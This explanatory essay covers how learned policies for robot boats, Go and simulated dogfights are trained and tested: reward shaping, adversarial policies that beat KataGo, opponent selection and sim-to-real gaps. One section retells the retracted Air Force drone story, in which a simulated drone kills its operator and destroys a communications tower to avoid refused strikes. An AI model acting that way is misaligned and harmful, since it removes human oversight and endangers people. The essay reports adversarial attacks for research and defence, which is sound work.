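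Even without an opponent, training that helps more vehicles reach their goal doesn't necessarily make them safer. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a benchmark for ship navigation, starts with a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and then improves it with further training. Two training methods raised the share of ships that reached their goal by between 1.7 and 8.1 percentage points, but collision rates stayed within 1.4 points of the original. In one test area, 93 percent of ships reached their goal under a standard reinforcement-learning method, with a collision rate of 65 percent, compared with 95 percent and 13 percent under the imitating policy. Another variant of reinforcement learning got over 99 percent of ships to their goal with a collision rate of 10 percent, so it is possible to improve both measures together.

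### Rewards along the way

When rewards are rare, designers commonly use *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for progress toward a tag or capture. A boat can then learn from the approach as well as the result. But a policy may learn to collect the small rewards and neglect the large ones.

One form of shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* of the game a *potential* φ(*s*), a number for how promising it is, and pays the boat for the change in potential:

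new reward = old reward + γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)

Here *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount. If a defender's potential is minus its distance from an attacker in metres, and we ignore the discount, it earns 8 by closing from 20 metres to 12. It loses the 8 if it drifts back to 20, so moving back and forth earns nothing. If the designer instead paid a flat bonus for every moment spent near the attacker, the defender could do well by following the attacker forever without tagging it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) that shaping by changes in potential leaves the best policy unchanged.

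Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, tried shaping in a simulated game of Aquaticus with one attacker and one defender, where only the defender learned. It faced either an easy attacker, which went back and forth along a fixed path to the flag, or a hard one, which steered around the defender. In this version, tags affected the score. If the defender tagged the attacker before it had the flag, the attacker lost 1 point and the defender gained 2. If the attacker was carrying the flag, it lost 2 points and the defender gained 1. The basic reward was these points multiplied by a constant, so reward and score already agreed before shaping, and the only difficulty was that points were rare.

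The edge of the field was among the hardest things for the boats to learn. Under the basic reward, a boat gets no penalty until it crosses the line and then gets the full penalty at once, so it has to leave the field to find out where it ends, in the worst case at every point along the boundary. This sudden penalty could also help explain why the learned boats of October 2023 hugged the borders, since in a simulator without currents, a metre inside the line is as safe as the middle of the field. Kliem and Dasgupta replaced it with a penalty that grows as the boat nears the edge. They also added a reward for coming close to the attacker.

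As printed, both formulas depend on the boat's distance at each step, not on the change in distance, so Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee does not cover them. Shaping made the defender learn faster against both attackers. It caused little or no loss of points against the easy attacker, but against the hard one the defender's final score was about 20 percent lower than without shaping, which suggests that the lack of a guarantee matters.

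Each added reward also had side effects. With the boundary penalty, the defender kept to a smaller area in the middle. This was effective against the easy attacker, which always came through the middle, but left gaps for the hard attacker to slip through. With both rewards, the defender chased the attacker out of the field and did worse against it than with either reward alone. Giving the boundary penalty about twice the weight of the tagging reward could fix this.

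Doubling the slopes of the rewards helped against the hard attacker. The defender's score settled after about 400,000 training steps instead of 550,000, without the earlier loss of points. But the same change worsened results against the easy attacker, which is a drawback when the aim is to prepare a boat for opponents its designer hasn't met. Testing settings is also slow, since a run of 600,000 steps took about 16 hours.

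Shaping had one clear advantage when training involved more than one opponent. With only the basic reward, a defender trained first against the easy attacker and then against the hard one gradually lost its ability to beat the easy one. With the reweighted shaping, it kept that ability while it improved against the hard attacker.

Kliem and Dasgupta also used shaping to pursue a goal that the game doesn't score, saving energy. They rewarded the defender for stopping or holding a steady course and penalised it for turning or changing speed. The defender learned to sit almost still beside its flag and tag the hard attacker on its way out instead of on its way in. They count this as a success because a second goal had shaped the boat's behaviour without significantly harming its play, but they report that its score fell by 50 to 60 percent. Waiting lowered the score because the defender loses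 1 point when the attacker grabs the flag and gains 1 for the tag that follows, for a total of zero, while an early tag would have earned it 2.

### Learning the reward from ranked games

Another way to avoid a badly chosen reward is to infer one from examples of play. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*. One version of it uses preferences: given two games, a person says which side's play was better, and a program looks for a reward that would rank them the same way. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the program's current guess assigns to the two games, it takes the probability that the second is better to be

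e^*R*₂ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If two games have equal totals, each has a 50 percent chance of being ranked higher, and a lead of 2 raises the leading game's chance to about 88 percent. The program then adjusts its scoring estimate to make the actual rankings more probable. People can rank the games by judging which went better, without working out what a tag is worth, but the ranking takes them many hours.

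*SPLASH!* uses this method for capture the flag, but without people doing the ranking. A person played 50 simulated games against the simulator's hand-written opponent and won 47. A program learned to imitate the person's choices. It then played hundreds more games, in each of which a computer replaced half, two thirds, five sixths or all of its choices with random ones. The method assumes that more randomness means worse play, so the share of random choices determines the ranking.

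The assumption sometimes fails, since a team can play at random and be lucky. *SPLASH!* therefore discards any pair in which the supposedly worse game had the better result or the better margin of captures. This uses the score to check the rankings, although the learned reward was meant to improve on the score. The check is sensible, but it makes the preferences depend more on the rules of the game than on anyone's judgement.

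*SPLASH!* also addresses a problem that D-REX, the main competing method, has with games a team can lose. D-REX compares short excerpts, and it always takes the better excerpt from the same point in its game as the worse one or a later point. This makes the learned reward rise as time passes. That suits tasks where progress is never lost, but a losing team is worse off at the end of a game than at the start. *SPLASH!* compares whole games, and it also requires the end of a won game to be worth more than the start of any game, and the end of a lost game to be worth less.

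In tests, the reward from *SPLASH!* rose when the learning team captured a flag and fell when its opponents did. The reward from D-REX fluctuated so much that the captures were hard to see. The *SPLASH!* reward also gave roughly the right value to games played better than any it had learned from, which matters if a policy is to outdo its human teacher.

In the paper's simulations, a policy that imitated the player's high-level choices, such as attack, guard or retreat, won 99 of 100 games against the hand-written opponent. A policy with the same network, trained on the same games but imitating the individual steering commands, won 2. This is strong evidence for learning at the level of tactics, and it agrees with what the 2023 entrants saw when they stopped steering directly. Both policies learned by imitation alone, so the result isn't evidence about the reward. The paper doesn't report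 a policy trained on the reward that *SPLASH!* found, and leaves that for future work.

In the games on the Charles River, the imitating policy won one, tied one and lost one, a much weaker record than in the simulator. Crowley and colleagues attribute this to currents, wind and differences between the real and simulated boats. *SPLASH!* takes these games as a sign that its method can learn accurate rewards for tasks of real-world complexity, but the reward had no part in steering these boats either. Training a policy for millions of steps to maximize the reward would be a harder test, because a reward that rates ordinary games accurately may still give a high score to an odd position that no person or imitator ever reached.

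### The rogue drone and the slowed boat

The best-known story of a machine exploiting its score describes an experiment that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator, who was keeping it from earning points. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

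After the story spread around the world, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He said that the scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. He still considered the outcome plausible.

The story works as a thought experiment. If destroyed targets are the only source of reward, the drone loses potential reward with every refusal, and penalizing one way of escaping refusals leaves the other ways open. But the story would require an unusual simulator, in which a programmer had made the operator and the tower things the drone could hit and then let it keep firing without approval once they were gone. If approval worked like a flag request in Aquaticus, the drone would gain nothing by silencing the operator.

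People devised a less dramatic, documented exploit of the rules. In the October 2023 competition, one rule-based entry took advantage of the compulsory safety behaviour that slowly brought stray boats back into the field. When its program classified an opponent as attacking but trying to dodge defenders, its boat manoeuvred to force the opponent over the boundary. The safety behaviour then slowed the opponent down, giving the boat time to go for the flag.

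The tactic broke no rule. The organisers had added the slowdown to protect the boats and didn't score it, but any rule that slows a boat gives its opponent some advantage. Beason and colleagues describe the tactic as part of the entry's design and don't report how often it worked, so it shows what a competitor thought worth trying more than what wins. A learning program could discover the same tactic without anyone having thought of it, if its simulator included the slowdown.

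## How the choice of opponent changes the result

How good a program looks depends partly on its opponent. For example, forcing an opponent over the boundary works only if the opponent tries to dodge. The default opponent of October 2023 drove straight for the flag, so the entry with this tactic would have had no chance to use it.

Testers can choose among four kinds of opponent. A fixed script does the same thing whatever the other side does. In *self-play*, a system plays a copy of itself. A varied population is a group of players with different habits. Finally, testers can study one system and build an adversary to beat it.

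### Three tactics in a circle

Imagine a boat game with only three tactics. *Rush* sends every boat at the flag. *Trap* keeps every boat at home to tag the attackers and then counterattacks. *Sneak* sends one boat around the edge while the others stand guard. Trap beats Rush, Sneak beats Trap, and Rush beats Sneak, each in 80 percent of games. Two teams using the same tactic each win half their games.

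Which tactic comes first depends on who enters. These are the win rates against three different fields of ten opponents:

| Field | Rush | Trap | Sneak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Rush, 2 Trap, 2 Sneak | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 2 Rush, 6 Trap, 2 Sneak | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 Rush, 2 Trap, 6 Sneak | 62% | 38% | 50% |

Every tactic finishes first in one field and last in another, although none of them has changed.

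*Exploitability* is a measure that doesn't depend on the field. For a policy π in a zero-sum game, it is

value of the game − result of π against its worst opponent

The value of a game is the result a side can guarantee itself by playing as well as possible. When the rules are the same for both sides, the value is 0.5, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Each of the three tactics wins only 20 percent of its games against its worst opponent, so each has an exploitability of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. A team that picks one of the three at random before every game wins half its games against any of them, because the opponent can't prepare for the choice. Its exploitability is therefore zero as long as opponents have only these three tactics.

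Nobody can calculate exploitability for a game as large as Aquaticus, because that would mean finding the best reply among all possible policies. Testers can only search for damaging opponents, and exploitability is at least as high as the most damaging one they find shows.

The definition also applies only to zero-sum games, and the 2024 Maritime Capture the Flag competition wasn't one. The "worst opponent" there might have been one that provoked collisions without trying to win.

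### Opponents that follow a script

Hoang, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Near-Optimal Adversarial Policy Switching for Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems*, measured what happens when a team prepares for one script and meets another. In their version of capture the flag, two or three wheeled robots a side move between ten lookout points in each half, and neither team knows which point holds the other's flag. The researchers wrote four tactics for the opposing team and had a computer tune one plan against each. A fifth plan could switch among the other four, and the computer tuned it against a team that kept changing tactics. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 simulated games, with 500 for capturing the flag:

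| Plan tuned against | vs 3 defenders | vs 2 defenders, 1 attacker | vs 1 defender, 2 attackers | vs 3 attackers | vs changing tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 defenders | 481 | 406 | 184 | 127 | 330 |
| 2 defenders, 1 attacker | 450 | 439 | 192 | 97 | 295 |
| 1 defender, 2 attackers | 296 | 139 | 374 | 190 | 264 |
| 3 attackers | 323 | 219 | 353 | 375 | 310 |
| Changing tactics | 469 | 400 | 333 | 301 | 387 |

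A tester with only the defensive script would rate the first plan the best of the five, but one with only the attacking script would rate it fourth, with about a quarter of the reward. The switching plan gave up just 12 points against the three defenders and never fell below 301.

Hoang and colleagues tested the switching plan only against the four tactics it had trained on. They also tried six opponents that changed tactics with different odds. A plan trained on a range of odds beat the plan trained on a single set by two to five points, out of nearly 400. A fifth tactic would have been a harder test than new odds.

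A human opponent can also add surprise. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* describes a trial on the Charles River in which seven robot boats protected a larger one from two intruders. One intruder was a robot that repeated a fixed pattern, and the other was a boat whose human operator could intrude whenever it seemed promising. In all five recorded intrusions, the boats with the shortest distance to travel went to intercept, as a central computer would have chosen. The trial measured which boats responded but not whether they stopped the intruder, and the results don't separate the scripted intruder from the human one.

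The same paper also uses fixed opponents as yardsticks for a three-boat Aquaticus team. Each boat keeps a running preference for attacking or defending, which it adjusts to its teammates' preferences. The number of intruders in the team's half determines how many boats defend, and the boats' distances from their flag determine which ones. Defenders also hunt together: the nearest steers just ahead of the intruder, and the others aim farther ahead to cut it off. The team played about 200 simulated games against each of three opponents, with these results:

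| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Grabs per game, for and against | Captures per game, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default team | 89.0% | 6.0% | 3.1 and 0.95 | 1.9 and 0.2 |
| Best earlier rule-based strategy | 65.0% | 11.5% | 1.9 and 1.0 | 0.95 and 0.35 |
| Itself without group allocation | 50.6% | 11.7% | 1.9 and 2.0 | 0.8 and 0.5 |

The first two rows describe the same program, so the drop from 89 to 65 percent comes entirely from the opponent. Even 65 percent may slightly overstate the program's strength. The earlier strategy had won the October 2023 competition with two boats, and the paper calls its three-boat version a straightforward extension. Rules written specifically for three boats might have been stronger.

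### Playing against oneself

A system that plays an exact copy of itself should win as often as it loses, so the result doesn't measure its strength. Self-play is mainly a way to train. The opponent improves along with the learner, so it is always at a suitable level, and nobody has to program it.

Playing a system against a copy of itself becomes a useful test once the copy differs in one respect. In the last row of the table, the opponent had the same steering, tagging and cut-off behaviours as the full system, but its boats ignored one another's preferences when choosing between attack and defence. This kind of comparison, called an *ablation*, can show whether one part of the system contributes to its wins, while wins against the default team show only that the system works as a whole.

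The full version won 50.6 percent of the games and lost 37.7 percent. It won about 57 percent of the untied games. With around 177 untied games, two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in twenty. The exact count is uncertain because the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 200 games. The two versions grabbed the flag almost equally often, and the full version led because it made more captures.

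The paper concludes that the boats' individual behaviours account for most of the improvement over older strategies, and that group allocation accounts for a smaller part, which might grow with larger teams. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how the reduced version performs against the default team or the earlier rules. If rankings can be circular, two versions that are nearly even with each other may perform differently against a third team. Testing the reduced version against those same two opponents would show how much allocation contributed to the 89 and 65 percent.

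### Varied opponents

A competition is an easy source of varied opponents, since every entrant brings different ideas. The census-based team played two ten-minute games on Lake Popolopen against entries from the 2024 Maritime Capture the Flag competition, both trained by reinforcement learning. It won one game 7 to 0, with three grabs and two captures, and the other 10 to 0, with six grabs and two captures.

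One game against each opponent is little evidence, and those entries came from a contest with different scoring. But failing to grab a single flag is poor under either set of rules, so the games suggest that the team's success wasn't limited to hand-written opponents.

Researchers can also create variety during training. The best-known example in capture the flag is DeepMind's set of agents for the video game Quake III, published in 2019. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes these agents as able to respond to a variety of opponents and match conditions. DeepMind attributed this partly to computer-generated maps, which kept the agents from memorising one arena.

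McKee and colleagues then tested the effects of varied maps and varied players separately. They used four simple grid games, including a two-against-two capture the flag in which three hits from a beam temporarily removed a player. To test maps, they trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 maps, then tested them on 100 new ones. In all four games, agents trained on more maps played better on the new ones, though usually slightly worse on the maps they had trained on.

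To test how other players affect performance, researchers trained populations of one to eight agents, and up to 16 in capture the flag, and mixed agents from different populations in the same games. They measured variety as roughly the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population would act differently in the same situation. Larger populations were generally more varied, but training with varied partners and opponents improved performance in only some of the games.

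Opponents that act differently may still share a weakness. Eight boats may take eight routes to the flag and all fail to notice an opponent approaching from behind. A win over a varied population is better evidence than a win over one script, but it covers only the kinds of play that a person or training program included.

### An opponent that lies down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took trained players and searched for the opponents they would do worst against. The players were simulated robots that had learned several contests by self-play. In one contest, a two-legged runner tries to cross a finish line and a two-legged blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, which should have prepared it for different styles of blocking.

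The researchers froze the runner's policy, so it could no longer learn, and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker earned reward only at the end of each game. It could observe the runner's actions but had no access to the runner's network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of what the original players had needed.

The ordinary blocker won 47 percent of games, while the new one won 86 percent and never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

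Gleave and colleagues found why the adversary won by hiding the blocker's position from the runner, replacing it in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. This raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 percent, but against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99 percent of games. The adversary had been winning because of how the runner's network responded to its posture. It needed a particular posture, because a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games.

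Self-play hadn't brought the runner and its training partner to an equilibrium, even after hundreds of millions of steps. If it had, no change of blocker could have lowered the runner's win rate, but the adversary lowered it a great deal.

The attack had limits, though. In a sumo contest between two-legged robots, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent, less than the best ordinary opponents. It did even worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because the adversary had fewer ways to influence what its victim observed. A four-legged robot's posture supplied 15 numbers to the victim, compared with 24 for a two-legged robot.

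### Losing at Go to a bad player

The simulated robots were clumsy by human standards, and a better player might have been harder to confuse. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo also learned by self-play, and is far stronger than the best human players when it has time to search ahead.

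As before, the victim, here KataGo, was frozen. The attackers could give its network any position and see the output, but couldn't inspect its weights. Their first adversary steered games into positions where KataGo passed too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search.

Wang and colleagues then blocked this weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the outcome. They trained a second adversary against this version, and it exploited a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time.

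KataGo lost most of its games to the adversary even with extensive search. The patched version lost 95.7 percent of its games when searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. The unpatched version lost 72 percent even when searching 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

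At 4,096 positions, the unpatched version of KataGo lost 97 percent of its games. If the players alternate colours, the value of the game is 0.5, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

Yet the adversary is bad at Go. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the circle of tactics also occurs in real games. The adversary only needed to learn what mistakes KataGo makes, and human experts who studied the adversary's games could use the same strategy to beat several top programs.

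Self-play removes weaknesses that a copy of the player can find. If neither side recognises the danger to a ring of stones, neither will attack one properly, and the mistake will seldom lose a training game. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, consider self-play the most likely remaining cause of the weakness. They reached this view partly by ruling out another explanation, so self-play is strongly suspected but not yet shown to be the cause.

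### Why defences failed

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with their runner, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10 percent. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to deal with an ordinary blocker. Training against both kinds of blocker mostly avoided this. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they had to lie on the ground and trip the runner instead of just confusing it.

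Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in Go. For the first, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with dangerous rings. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that its network evaluated groups of stones using small neighbourhoods, which might fail for a large ring.

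New adversaries beat all three to some degree, even when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. After training on ring positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8 percent of the computing that had gone into the defence, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent. Its strategy changed only slightly. Human players barely notice the difference between such variations, but each one was apparently a new problem for KataGo.

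If the organisers of a yearly contest reuse last year's attack, they may conclude that an entry has fixed its weakness when it has only learned to recognise one example of it. The attackers therefore need to train again after every defence.

The arms race still helped the defended program. One new adversary, built with less than 5 percent of the computing used to build that program, won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. An attacker would therefore need more computing to beat a program that searches more positions. Tseng and colleagues treat the computing an attacker needs as a separate measure of robustness, and testers could report it next to the win rate.

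A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the cause may be the adversary's training rather than the target's robustness. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the version of KataGo it was meant to beat. The final adversary beat every version, including those three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

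*Keep on Going* (2025) addresses the same problem in training two-legged robots to move. In the usual zero-sum setup, the attacker may stop improving, and the robot can then learn to resist only a weak attacker. *Keep on Going* rewards the attacker for causing safety failures such as falls, as well as for lowering the robot's reward, which gives it a more direct incentive to find serious faults.

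Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them, and using training methods that maintain a varied population of strategies. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while others try to beat it. That would be awkward for vehicles because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, makers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it so that further learning can't introduce new faults. Freezing keeps the test results meaningful, but it also lets an attacker search for weaknesses in a policy that doesn't change.

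### Would this work on boats and drones?

Gleave's study used simulated robots, and the other study used Go, where moves are executed exactly, so neither shows that a physical boat would lose to an opponent that behaves strangely. There are good reasons to think it could, and some reasons to think that beating a boat this way would be harder.

The blocker changed the runner's observations only by moving its own body, and the Go adversary made only legal moves. A boat or drone could likewise affect what an opponent observes by choosing where it goes and how it turns. Any fixed rule for reacting to an opponent, learned or not, lets the opponent influence the reaction. For example, the October 2023 entry classed a boat as a defender if the boat waited long enough before crossing the midline.

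However, confusing a boat through posture is probably difficult. A simulated Aquaticus boat receives only a few numbers about each opponent, fewer than either of the robots that Gleave and colleagues tested. If they are right that an adversary needs many numbers to manipulate, this would make the boat harder to confuse. They may be wrong, because their evidence compares two kinds of robot that also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over, and because KataGo lost even though an attacker in Go has few choices on each turn. An adversary on the water might do better by exploiting the defenders' tactics, for example by drawing both of them to one side.

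Access to the victim could be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. All these adversaries trained over many games against a frozen copy of the victim. A rival at a competition may see an entry play only a few times, and an enemy may see even less. But an attacker may not need the exact system. Without further training, the adversary trained against KataGo also won some games against other Go programs, including 2.5 percent against the vision transformer searching 512 positions per move. That rate is low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. Boats that share a simulator, control software and training method may well share some weaknesses.

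Wind, currents and radio delays could spoil an attack that depends on precise movements, but they could also make the attack easier by pushing the victim into unfamiliar situations. The physical games described so far don't show which happens. Hoang and colleagues demonstrated their method on real robots only once, with three robots playing against two that followed defensive scripts. The census-based team's opponents on Lake Popolopen were competition entries, not adversaries trained to beat it.

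Existing tools would make a direct test fairly simple. Researchers could freeze a good Aquaticus policy, train an adversary against it in Pyquaticus, and run both on the river. They would also need to run the same policy against an ordinary opponent on the same days, to separate the adversary's effect from the weather's.

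## What is lost between simulator and field

An adversary trained in Pyquaticus would still have to beat its victim on the water, where wind and current act on both. Most learned policies have to make a similar move from simulator to field, because learning takes far more play than real vehicles can provide. The three river games that Crowley and colleagues ran lasted 38 minutes in all. At that rate, a hundred games would take more than 21 hours, not counting the time to launch and recharge the boats, while a hundred simulated games are a routine test. Real drones also break when they crash. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing policy trained for 200 million steps in about 27 hours on one graphics card, with 144 simulated races running at once and no drones damaged in crashes.

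A trained policy can run on a real boat only if the boat supplies the same kind of observations as the simulator and can carry out the same actions. In Pyquaticus, a program called the bridge runs on each boat's onboard computer and translates between the policy and the boat's control software. It converts the positions, tags and flags that the control software has stored into the format used in training, then passes the policy's chosen speed and heading back. The bridge and the simulator share the code that handles observations and actions, so the policy can run on the boat without changes.

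In the middle stage, before the river games, the team ran the real control software with simulated boats. This confirmed that messages passed correctly between the policy and the software, and it spared the team the long troubleshooting that usually precedes a field experiment. But Crowley and colleagues give no win rate for this stage. A hundred games at this stage could have shown how much of the later drop came from the software and the vehicle model, and how much from the river.

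### Three games on the Charles River

On the river, Crowley and colleagues used the human-imitating policy that had won 99 of 100 simulated games against the hand-written opponent. Its average margin across those games was 1.89 captures. According to *SPLASH!*, the people it learned from had pressed keys to choose among seven behaviours for each boat, and ready-made code did the steering.

The policy had learned a useful tactic from them. One boat stays home to guard the flag while the other travels along the edge of the field towards the far corner. Because they face so little threat, both opponents tend to leave their own flag and attack. The guard tags one and tags or traps the other, while its partner takes the undefended flag.

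On the river, the policy played the same opponent with two physical boats a side. Its own figures come first in each pair:

| Game | Length | Captures | Grabs | Tags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 848 seconds | 1–2 | 2–4 | 6–1 | Loss |
| 2 | 570 seconds | 2–1 | 2–2 | 5–1 | Win |
| 3 | 891 seconds | 2–2 | 3–3 | 6–1 | Tie |
| Total | 2,309 seconds | 5–5 | 7–9 | 17–3 | |

Crowley and colleagues saw the same tactics on the river as in the simulator, and the policy's boats made 17 tags to their opponents' 3. But the average margin fell from 1.89 captures in the simulator to zero on the river.

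The route along the edge of the field caused part of the trouble. Several times, the river's current pushed the attacking boat out of bounds, which counted as a tag and sent it home. Crowley and colleagues suspect that the policy would otherwise have made more captures. The edge was safe in the simulator where the policy learned to play, because there were no currents and invisible walls bounced any straying boat back into the field.

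At 1.5 metres per second, a boat takes 53 seconds to travel 80 metres. In that time, a sideways current of only 0.1 metres per second would carry it more than 5 metres off course unless it corrected its heading. The policy was poorly equipped to make that correction because it received only the present state of the game and couldn't compare the boat's recent positions to detect the drift.

The boats also followed wavy paths. One reason was that the simulated boat didn't match the physical one, a small craft called the Heron. The bigger reason, according to Crowley and colleagues, was that the steering swung between extremes. The boats had only four commands: stop, go straight ahead, or turn towards a heading 135 degrees to the left or right, with all movement at full speed. To hold a course slightly to the right, a boat had to keep switching commands. Each swing lengthened the trip, and a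 physical boat handles such commands worse than a simulated one because it takes time to respond.

After the games, the developers changed the simulator:

- They removed the invisible walls. A boat that leaves the field now has to drive back in.
- They let policies receive past observations as well as the present one, so that a policy can detect drift.
- They added continuous commands, which allow any heading and any speed up to the maximum.
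- They updated the models of the Heron and its steering controller to match the latest MOOS-IvP versions.

Crowley and colleagues had yet to add currents, radio delays and lost messages to the simulator. They don't report a rematch with the improved simulator, so their list of causes is plausible but untested.

*Sim2Sea* (2026) provides some support. It moved a navigation policy from a simulator to a 17-ton uncrewed vessel in open water. The full version was trained with *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's physical properties at random so that the policy can't rely on any one set of values. It also had a memory component that processed past observations. The vessel's path oscillated rapidly when the randomisation was removed, and the vessel manoeuvred erratically and collided with obstacles when the memory component was removed. The fixed obstacles existed only on the software's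 map, and there was no opponent, but removing one component at a time gives clearer evidence about causes than watching three games.

### How big was the drop?

Suppose the river made no difference, so that the policy still had a 99 percent chance of winning each game. The probability of its winning one game or none out of three would be

3 × 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. The 99 percent is itself an estimate, and a policy with a true win rate of about 94.5 percent could also win 99 of 100 games with a bit of luck. Even then, the probability of such a poor result on the river would be below 1 percent. Something about the move clearly hurt the policy.

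Three games are too few to show how large the drop is. One win in three gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 percent for the policy's true win rate on the river. The policy may now almost never win, or it could still beat this opponent nine times out of ten. The calculation counts the tie as a game not won. It also treats the games as independent, although similar weather would affect games in similar ways.

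The opponent was on the same river in the same type of boat, so the drop in the policy's win rate reflects both the harm to its own play and any harm to its opponent's. The current might have hurt a team less if it stayed away from the edges, and an opponent that favored the edges as the policy did might have lost more. A sim-to-real gap measured by wins is therefore specific to the pair of players tested.

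### Robots that act out of step

Testing in a second, more realistic simulator can also measure the gap before anyone uses a physical robot. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, did this with small robot cars that carry blocks and folding ramps. Two teams compete to build a two-storey structure, with one block too few for both to finish. Zhao and colleagues trained the robots by reinforcement learning in a fast, simplified simulator, then tested them in a slower, more realistic one.

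One team or the other completed its structure in 73 percent of games in the fast simulator and 43 percent in the realistic one. The completion rate for a cooperative task, in which the robots arranged blocks into letters, fell further, from 97 to 47 percent.

The main cause was timing. In the fast simulator, all the robots start and finish each action together. A physical robot takes longer to start from rest than to keep rolling, and longer to turn than to go straight, so one robot may still be finishing its last action when its teammate begins the next. This leads to arrangements of robots and blocks that never came up in training.

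Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced 30 percent of the robots' actions during training with a stop, to imitate actions that fail. They also ran the trained policy in the realistic simulator, recorded some of the unfamiliar situations it got into, and used them as starting positions for more training in the fast simulator. With both remedies, the completion rate in the competitive game rose from 43 percent (13 of 30 games) to 67 percent (20 of 30). Two equally good methods would differ by that much roughly one time in ten. Results on the cooperative task also improved, by 30 percentage points, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

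The paper calls these "Sim2Real" results, but both figures come from simulators. For the physical robots, Zhao and colleagues mention a relatively low success rate before the remedies but give no number. As on the Charles River, the plan carried over more easily than the success rate. In both simulators and the real arena, a robot used a learned tactic of driving into the other team's area and raising a block to obstruct the building work.

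### Dogfights with perfect information

In the finale of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a program by the contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0 in a simulated dogfight, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the match. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) write in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the purpose was to explore whether AI agents could effectively learn basic fighter manoeuvres.

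The second-place program, from Lockheed Martin, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by the program's developers, Pope, Ide and colleagues, describes the simulator. It modeled the F-16's flight realistically but gave the programs unrealistically good information about their opponent. Fifty times a second, each program could receive the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation, rate of turn and damage, with no sensor noise. A pilot in a real cockpit has to find the other aircraft, estimate its speed and angle, and keep track of it through hard turns.

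The gun was simplified as well. A program damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of the nose, 2 degrees across and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − *d*) / 2500

so it was 1 at the nearest range and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. No bullet had to travel to the target. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost, and a fight with no winner after five minutes was a draw.

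These rules favour precise aim, and Heron's program exploited this. GTRI says the program won by turning to face its opponents and shooting, a difficult manoeuvre that fighter pilots don't typically use. If two aircraft approach head-on at 800 feet per second each, they cross the whole range of the gun in about 1.6 seconds. A program that gets exact positions 50 times a second can correct its aim almost 80 times in that time. A pilot can make a few corrections at most, and in a real aircraft would also have to think about a collision.

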